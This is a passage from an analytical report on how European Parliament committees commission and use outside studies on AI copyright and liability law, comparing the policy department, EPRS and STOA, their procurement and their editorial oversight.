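Parliament's use of Lucchi's study is easier to document. The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), for which Voss was again rapporteur, cites the study by name in its preamble. JURI approved the report on 28 January 2026, according to MLex's *Report on copyright rules and genAI published by EU lawmakers* (2026), and the full Parliament backed it on 10 March, as Euronews reported in *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). The report is not binding, but Parliament can use it to press the Commission to propose a law.

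The citation proves that someone knew about the study, which is not surprising, as JURI had ordered it. The preamble has about 30 such references, including treaties, directives and a report on the same subject by the EU's Intellectual Property Office. To find out whether Lucchi had any influence, one has to compare the contents:

| Subject | Lucchi's advice | The Parliament's report |
|---|---|---|
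| Opt-outs from AI training | Harmonise them | Finds current systems often impractical; favours a few standard machine-readable formats, possibly run by the Intellectual Property Office |
| Transparency | Make it an obligation | Favours an itemised list of every protected work used |
| Payment | Fair licensing models | Treats fair pay for creators as a key question, and says new licences do not make up for past unauthorised use |
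| Missing information | Not among the main recommendations in the abstract | Favours a presumption, which the company can rebut, that it used the work |

The study and the committee's position agree on the direction, and the members went further on the details. But harmonised opt-outs and transparency were common demands, so the committee could have reached the same position without the study. An unusual proposal that appeared first in Lucchi's text and then in Voss's draft or an amendment would be better evidence of influence. The presumption of use would be a good candidate, and comparing the full study with the drafts and their dates would show where it appeared first.

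As summarised in the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Parliament publishes study on generative AI and copyright*, Lucchi describes three scenarios for the future. Adopting all of his recommendations leads to legal certainty and payment for creators, adopting some leads to endless lawsuits, and inaction leads to the collapse of sustainable creative industries. These scenarios are open to criticism because they leave out the possibility that full adoption goes badly, for example because licences cost too much for small European developers. But they are meant as illustrations, and before it voted the committee also received the separate economic analysis, which compares several policies, including an exception for AI training and statutory licensing.

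### Why the department might return to the same author

Nobody has published why Bertolini got the second study. At least four explanations are possible, and more than one could be true.

The field may be small, since few academics know tort law, AI and EU legislation well enough to write more than 100 pages on all three. But Bertolini had competitors, whom he cites in his footnotes. Ernst Karner, Bernhard Koch and Mark Geistfeld wrote a comparative study of AI liability, and in 2023 they edited a book on the subject with Wendehorst, who had already worked for the department. Without the list of people the department approached and their answers, it is unclear whether any of them was available or interested in 2025.

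Or the department may have preferred an author who had already produced a usable study for the same committee, which would be reasonable for an official with a deadline. If that was the reason, there should be a favourable internal assessment of the 2020 study, and other reliable authors should also have received further work.

A third possibility is that the officials were already familiar with Bertolini. Giorgio Mussa was the administrator responsible in 2020 and Mariusz Maciejewski in 2025, so the second order did not depend on the same official managing both studies. Maciejewski also worked with other authors, since he managed Sartor and Dal Pont's paper. He could still have learned of Bertolini from colleagues or files. The emails in which somebody first suggested Bertolini would be the best evidence, along with any scores for rival offers.

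The reference number on the 2025 study's back cover contains the letters IC, where JURI's 2011 framework tender had FWC. The study does not define IC, but if it stands for an individual contract, the department dealt with Bertolini directly and did not get his name from a framework supplier.

The department may have hired Bertolini again because the committee liked his views, although in 2020 he had argued against the division by risk that the Parliament then adopted. A more general preference for authors who favour regulation is harder to rule out. None of the authors in the table advised the EU to leave their subject alone, and Bertolini's support for strict liability matched the Parliament's position since 2020. This could mean that sceptics of regulation are not asked, or that a committee that makes laws asks questions about laws and gets answers to match.

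One repeat author is too few to decide between these explanations. To test them properly, a researcher would have to go through all the department's studies over about ten years, record whether each author had agreed with the rapporteur, and see who received another order. The researcher would also need the names of the losing candidates to tell whether the department passed over a critic or never had an offer from one.

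## Who controls the text, and how the work differs from EPRS and STOA research

After the Parliament signs the contract, the committee influences the study mainly through the question it has already asked. The department's administrator responsible for the study deals with the author during the work, and the author decides what to conclude.

The wording of a committee's question can considerably narrow the options a study considers. Bertolini wrote his 2025 study while the AI Liability Directive was still pending, and three of his four options begin with keeping the directive in some form. A committee that had asked only how to help people injured by AI might have received a study comparing the directive with, say, a public compensation fund. It isn't clear whether JURI or Bertolini chose the four options.

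The European Parliament says its policy departments "commission and oversee" outside studies. As part of this oversight, the administrator presumably reads and comments on drafts and checks that the text meets the specification. The department can probably also withhold payment for a text that is unfinished or off topic.

Comments can be technical or political. An official might use the same email to ask an author to update a passage on German law and to soften a criticism of the Commission. Only the correspondence would show what the official wanted and whether the author agreed.

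### The title pages of the 2025 liability study

The title pages of Bertolini are the only public account of who did what on that study. They leave a lot open:

| Line | What a reader learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Author: Andrea Bertolini, with his post | Who answers for the opinions | Whether he has other paid work in the field |
| Administrator responsible: Mariusz Maciejewski | Which official managed the study | What the official asked him to change |
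| Editorial assistant: Ivona Klecan | Who helped to produce it | Whether the help went beyond language and layout |
| "About the editor", above a description of the policy departments | The department considers itself the editor | Which editorial rules it follows |
| Manuscript completed in July 2025 | How current the text is | How many drafts came before it |
| Disclaimer | The opinions are not necessarily the Parliament's | Whether anybody checked the facts |
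| © European Union, 2025 | Who holds the copyright | What the contract allows the author to do with the text |

The disclaimer makes the author solely responsible for the opinions, so formally he has the last word on the conclusions. But it does not guarantee that officials left the text unchanged or that they checked it. The published study contains at least one factual error, the key finding about electronic personhood. The author and Parliament can also still agree under the disclaimer, as they largely did on strict liability. The disclaimer is probably standard wording, since it refers to "authors" although the study has only one.

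Under the terms on the study's title pages, anyone may reproduce or translate it for non-commercial purposes if they acknowledge the source, tell the Parliament beforehand and send it a copy. A publisher selling a translation would need separate permission. The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, where Bertolini works, offers the same PDF in its online repository but lists the licence as public domain. The title pages are the safer guide.

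### Rules on editing and conflicts of interest

The department does not appear to have a public editorial code. Such a code would set out what an administrator may ask an author to change, how many revisions the department can demand and when it can refuse a text. It could also cover whether authors may use AI tools and whether they must disclose it.

Some of the department's rules on revision or refusal may be in its tender documents and contracts, which are the first place to look for them. When EPRS advertised a large framework contract in 2023, it published the procurement documents online for free and referred bidders to a draft contract for the conditions of the work.

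The rules on conflicts of interest are firmer, at least for officials. The Financial Regulation forbids anyone who handles EU money from acting when their own interests conflict with the Union's. A contractor's duties can also come from the contract. The European Court of Auditors' *General conditions for the service contract*, for example, define a conflict of interest as a situation that compromises the contractor's "impartial and objective performance of the contract" for family or other reasons. The Court wrote these conditions for its own purchases, and the Parliament's may differ.

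A professor of AI law might advise a developer, represent victims in court, or have spent ten years defending one theory of liability. An author could disclose the paid work in one line. Defending a theory is a normal part of an academic career, and the department could hardly avoid authors who have done so without hiring people who know less. The title pages of Bertolini's study contain no declaration of interests and no statement about AI tools. This is not evidence that he had a conflict or used such tools, but readers cannot tell either way.

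### An independent author and a neutral text

The Parliament describes the work of its policy departments as "independent expertise". *Expertise in the Fields of Industry (Lot 1)*, its framework tender for the industry committee, asks for "independent expert advice". Both phrases allow an author to argue firmly for one side, because independence means that nobody with a stake in the result dictates the answer.

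The department was open about the position Bertolini took. According to the abstract on the Parliament's website, Bertolini's study "advocates for a strict liability regime". A clear recommendation like this is probably more useful to a rapporteur than a survey without one, provided that members realise they are reading an argument.

They can still ask whether the argument is fair to the alternatives. Bertolini assessed all four of his options on the balance between EU and national law, expected efficiency, and effect on innovation. But he gave the two options he rejected about two pages each, and the two he could accept four to five pages each. Part of the difference is because a new liability rule takes longer to explain than a withdrawal. He also gives his verdict in advance in some headings, such as one on "the failure of the PLD" (the Product Liability Directive).

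### How EPRS works

EPRS does some of its legislative work without a committee request. In 2012 the Bureau created a directorate for impact assessment, which is now part of EPRS. One of its units routinely publishes "initial appraisals", which summarise the Commission's impact assessments and judge their quality (EPRS, 2020). Committees can also ask the unit for more work, including further impact assessments. The unit therefore usually starts from the Commission's evidence, whereas the department starts from the committee's questions.

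EPRS has its own framework contracts for outside help. The European Parliament's *External Expertise for Ex-ante Impact Assessment, Ex-post Evaluation, Estimating European Added Value* (2023) is the notice for a nine-lot tender worth an estimated €5.7 million. EPRS ran the tender with the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. Lot 5, estimated at €750,000, is the closest match to the department's field because it covers constitutional and legal affairs, civil liberties, justice and home affairs. In every lot, the quality of the methodology and team counts for 70 percent of a bid's score and price for 30 percent.

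Under these weights, a better team can beat a cheaper one if the price difference is not too large. Suppose one institute scores 90 out of 100 for quality and asks €50,000, while another scores 75 and asks €35,000. Under a common formula, though EPRS may use another, the cheapest offer gets all 30 price points and the others get proportionally fewer. The better institute then wins with 84 points (63 for quality and 21 for price), against 82.5 for the cheaper one (52.5 and 30). If the better institute had asked €55,000, it would have lost.

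Lot 5 turned out to be popular. In the European Parliament's *Negotiated procedure without publication of a contract notice* (2026), EPRS raised its ceiling to €1.125 million, exactly 50 percent above the original estimate. It explained that committees and other clients had wanted more studies than expected and that prices had also been higher than forecast. The contract runs until September 2028, and the suppliers compete again for individual orders. There are four:

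- Asterisk Research and Analysis, Berlin
- CEPS, Brussels
- Milieu Consulting, Brussels
- Tetra Tech International Development, Delft

Milieu and Tetra Tech share a basic contract number, so they may work as one team, although EPRS counted four tenders. None of the four suppliers is a university, but a supplier can add a professor to its team.

CEPS also led three lots for LIBE until February 2025. A committee that asks both the department and EPRS in order to get a second opinion could get advice from the same institute twice.

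Individual academics can apply to EPRS directly, even without an institute. EPRS's *Application to tender for academic contributions* invites experts to join a list for research and peer review, which is open until March 2030. EPRS doesn't promise them any work and expects that the list may have more names than it needs. EPRS can ask experts on the list to review a study before publication, but it is less clear how often it does.

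### How STOA works

At STOA, members of the Parliament steer the research. Four of the 27 panel members form its bureau, according to STOA (2024), which also quotes the view that STOA is "the best place for a depoliticised debate" on academic freedom. Depoliticised debate is an ambitious aim for a body run by politicians, but the panel's work is less tied to a vote on one proposal than a committee's. STOA's *History and mission* describes a need for "independent, impartial and accessible information", which is closer to a promise of neutrality than the department's "independent expertise".

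STOA has also worked on written rules for its research. According to the minutes of a January 2024 meeting, its panel discussed draft guidelines for conducting and publishing studies (STOA, 2024). Marc Angel, a Luxembourg Socialist, summarised how the draft had developed, and the panel went through open questions from Lina Gálvez Muñoz, a Spanish Socialist. Anyone who needs the final rules should ask for the version the panel adopted, if it adopted one.

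STOA previously found its authors through a system based on calls for expressions of interest. CORDIS's *New rules for Parliament's Scientific and Technological Options Assessment unit* describes rules that replaced this system with public calls for tenders, after which outside contractors were to carry out the studies. STOA's panel had 15 voting members at the time.

By 2018 STOA was using a framework contract as its main source of outside expertise. The European Parliament's *Multiple framework service contract in 5 lots* had a total value of €2.99 million, divided equally between the lots. Quality counted for 67 percent and price for 33 percent, and a bid needed at least 65 of 100 quality points before STOA looked at the price.

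The lot closest to AI was "Potentials and challenges of the information society", though its description doesn't mention AI. Five of the six bidders won places, including the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which won a place in all five lots. The tender database DevelopmentAid lists a later STOA framework contract as awarded but doesn't give its value or suppliers.

The three services compare as follows:

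| | The department | EPRS impact assessment | STOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A committee, through its coordinators | A committee; EPRS starts initial appraisals itself | Members, through the panel |
| Who steers | The administrator responsible | EPRS officials; members may see drafts | The panel of 27 members |
| Who writes | Mostly outside academics, for AI studies | Staff for routine appraisals; often outside experts for longer studies | Mainly outside contractors |
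| How it finds authors | Separate contracts and frameworks | Frameworks, smaller tenders and an open list | A framework contract |
| Peer review | No reviewer named in the 2025 liability study | A list of possible reviewers; use unclear | Unclear from the 2018 contract |
| Whose view a study contains | The author's | The author's, though readers often credit EPRS | The author's |

### Drafts before members: the copyright review of 2015

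EPRS once showed members a draft well before publication, and the process is unusually well documented. In *Review of the EU copyright framework*, Ohlig (2016) asked the Parliament for all documents about that review, including drafts, and the Parliament sent a list of documents and a link to the files.

JURI's chair asked the Conference of Committee Chairs for an assessment of the 2001 copyright directive. EPRS then bought the assessment in four parts. It advertised the main study on the Parliament's website as a contract of up to €60,000, which CEPS won, and ordered three briefing papers under a framework contract. CEPS, Milieu and the consultancy VVA presented the work.

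CEPS presented its draft of the main study to JURI's working group on copyright. JURI itself then heard about that draft and preliminary versions of the briefing papers. The contractors later presented the final review to the working group.

Members therefore had at least two chances to react before the text was final. This could have been useful, since a member who knows the file can spot a missing issue or a misunderstanding. But a contractor who hopes for further orders may tone down a finding that an influential member dislikes, even if nobody asks.

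The list of documents contains minutes of the meetings but no separate written comments on the drafts, and it doesn't prove that members changed anything. However, the Parliament released both the drafts and the final text, so a researcher could compare them and check any changes against the minutes. A similar request for the department's AI studies would be the most direct way to find out how much the text changed after the first draft.

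### One committee, two studies on AI liability

JURI received advice on the AI Liability Directive from both EPRS and the Policy Department. *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024) is the extra impact assessment that the committee ordered from EPRS. Bertolini's study for the department followed ten months later.

| | Hacker for EPRS, 2024 | Bertolini for the department, 2025 |
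|---|---|---|
| Main task | Test the Commission's impact assessment on specific questions | Assess liability law for AI and the options after the planned withdrawal |
| Products covered | General-purpose and other "high-impact" AI, and software | High-risk AI |
| Basis of liability | A mix of fault-based and strict liability | Strict liability, with a fault rule as a compromise |
| Form of the law | A regulation on software liability | Ideally a regulation on high-risk AI |

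Hacker found that the Commission had not explored all the regulatory options and had cut its cost-benefit analysis short, especially for strict liability. A committee can use this sort of criticism against the Commission even if it dislikes Hacker's own proposal. Bertolini concentrated on how the rules would work in court and did not supply the missing analysis of costs.

Their advice would also lead to different laws. If a hospital booking program that used no AI deleted an urgent appointment, Hacker's software regulation could cover the damage, but Bertolini's proposal would not. The scope Hacker wanted would include a general chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice, while Bertolini's proposal would include it only if the system counted as high-risk. Both authors wanted to avoid a patchwork of national rules and thought strict liability should have a larger role than the Commission had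 given it.

The contrast is at least as likely to come from the authors as from the two services. EPRS and the department each published one outside author's recommendations. The timing also differed, since Hacker wrote before the Commission announced the withdrawal. The large EPRS framework of 2023 probably played no part in choosing him, because if its four-year term ends in September 2028, it began around September 2024, the month his study came out.

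Like Agence Europe, the legal website MediaLaws credited Hacker's advice to an institution. Its *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* used the subtitle "Key EPRS Amendments", which could make a member think that the Parliament's permanent research staff had reached a common position.

### Research on how lawmakers use expertise

*Impact assessment in EU lawmaking*, a thesis at Leiden University, offers a method for studying what happens to such advice. It sets out a typology of the possible uses of an impact assessment and applies it to case studies, including the EU's chemicals regulation and its air quality strategy. Besides the EU's main institutions, it examines the roles of national institutions, advisory bodies and private actors.

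The cases concern impact assessments, not the department's studies, so they cannot show how often JURI or LIBE follows an author's advice. But the same approach would suit the AI studies. A researcher would first define what counts as use, such as changing an amendment, defending a position already taken or questioning the Commission, and then follow several proposals from the study to the vote. Counting citations alone would miss a member who used an argument without naming its author.

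### Checks for any study

1. Find out who ordered it. A committee represents several political groups, but a group can also sign contracts of its own, as Greens/EFA's *Direct service contract* shows. A study bought that way has a single political client.
2. Look for an "External author" on the Parliament's web page, and attribute the advice to that person.
3. Look for a named reviewer and a declaration of interests. If there is neither, check the author's university page and earlier publications for paid work or a long-held position.
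4. Compare the options. See whether the author asked the same questions of each, and whether the rejected ones got a serious hearing.
5. Check two or three facts from the summary against their original sources. Members are most likely to repeat these.
6. Search for a study by another service on the same proposal, and check whether the same institute wrote both.
7. If the study matters enough, ask the Parliament for the specification, every draft and the administrator's comments. Ask for the comments by name, because a request for "drafts" may not bring them.
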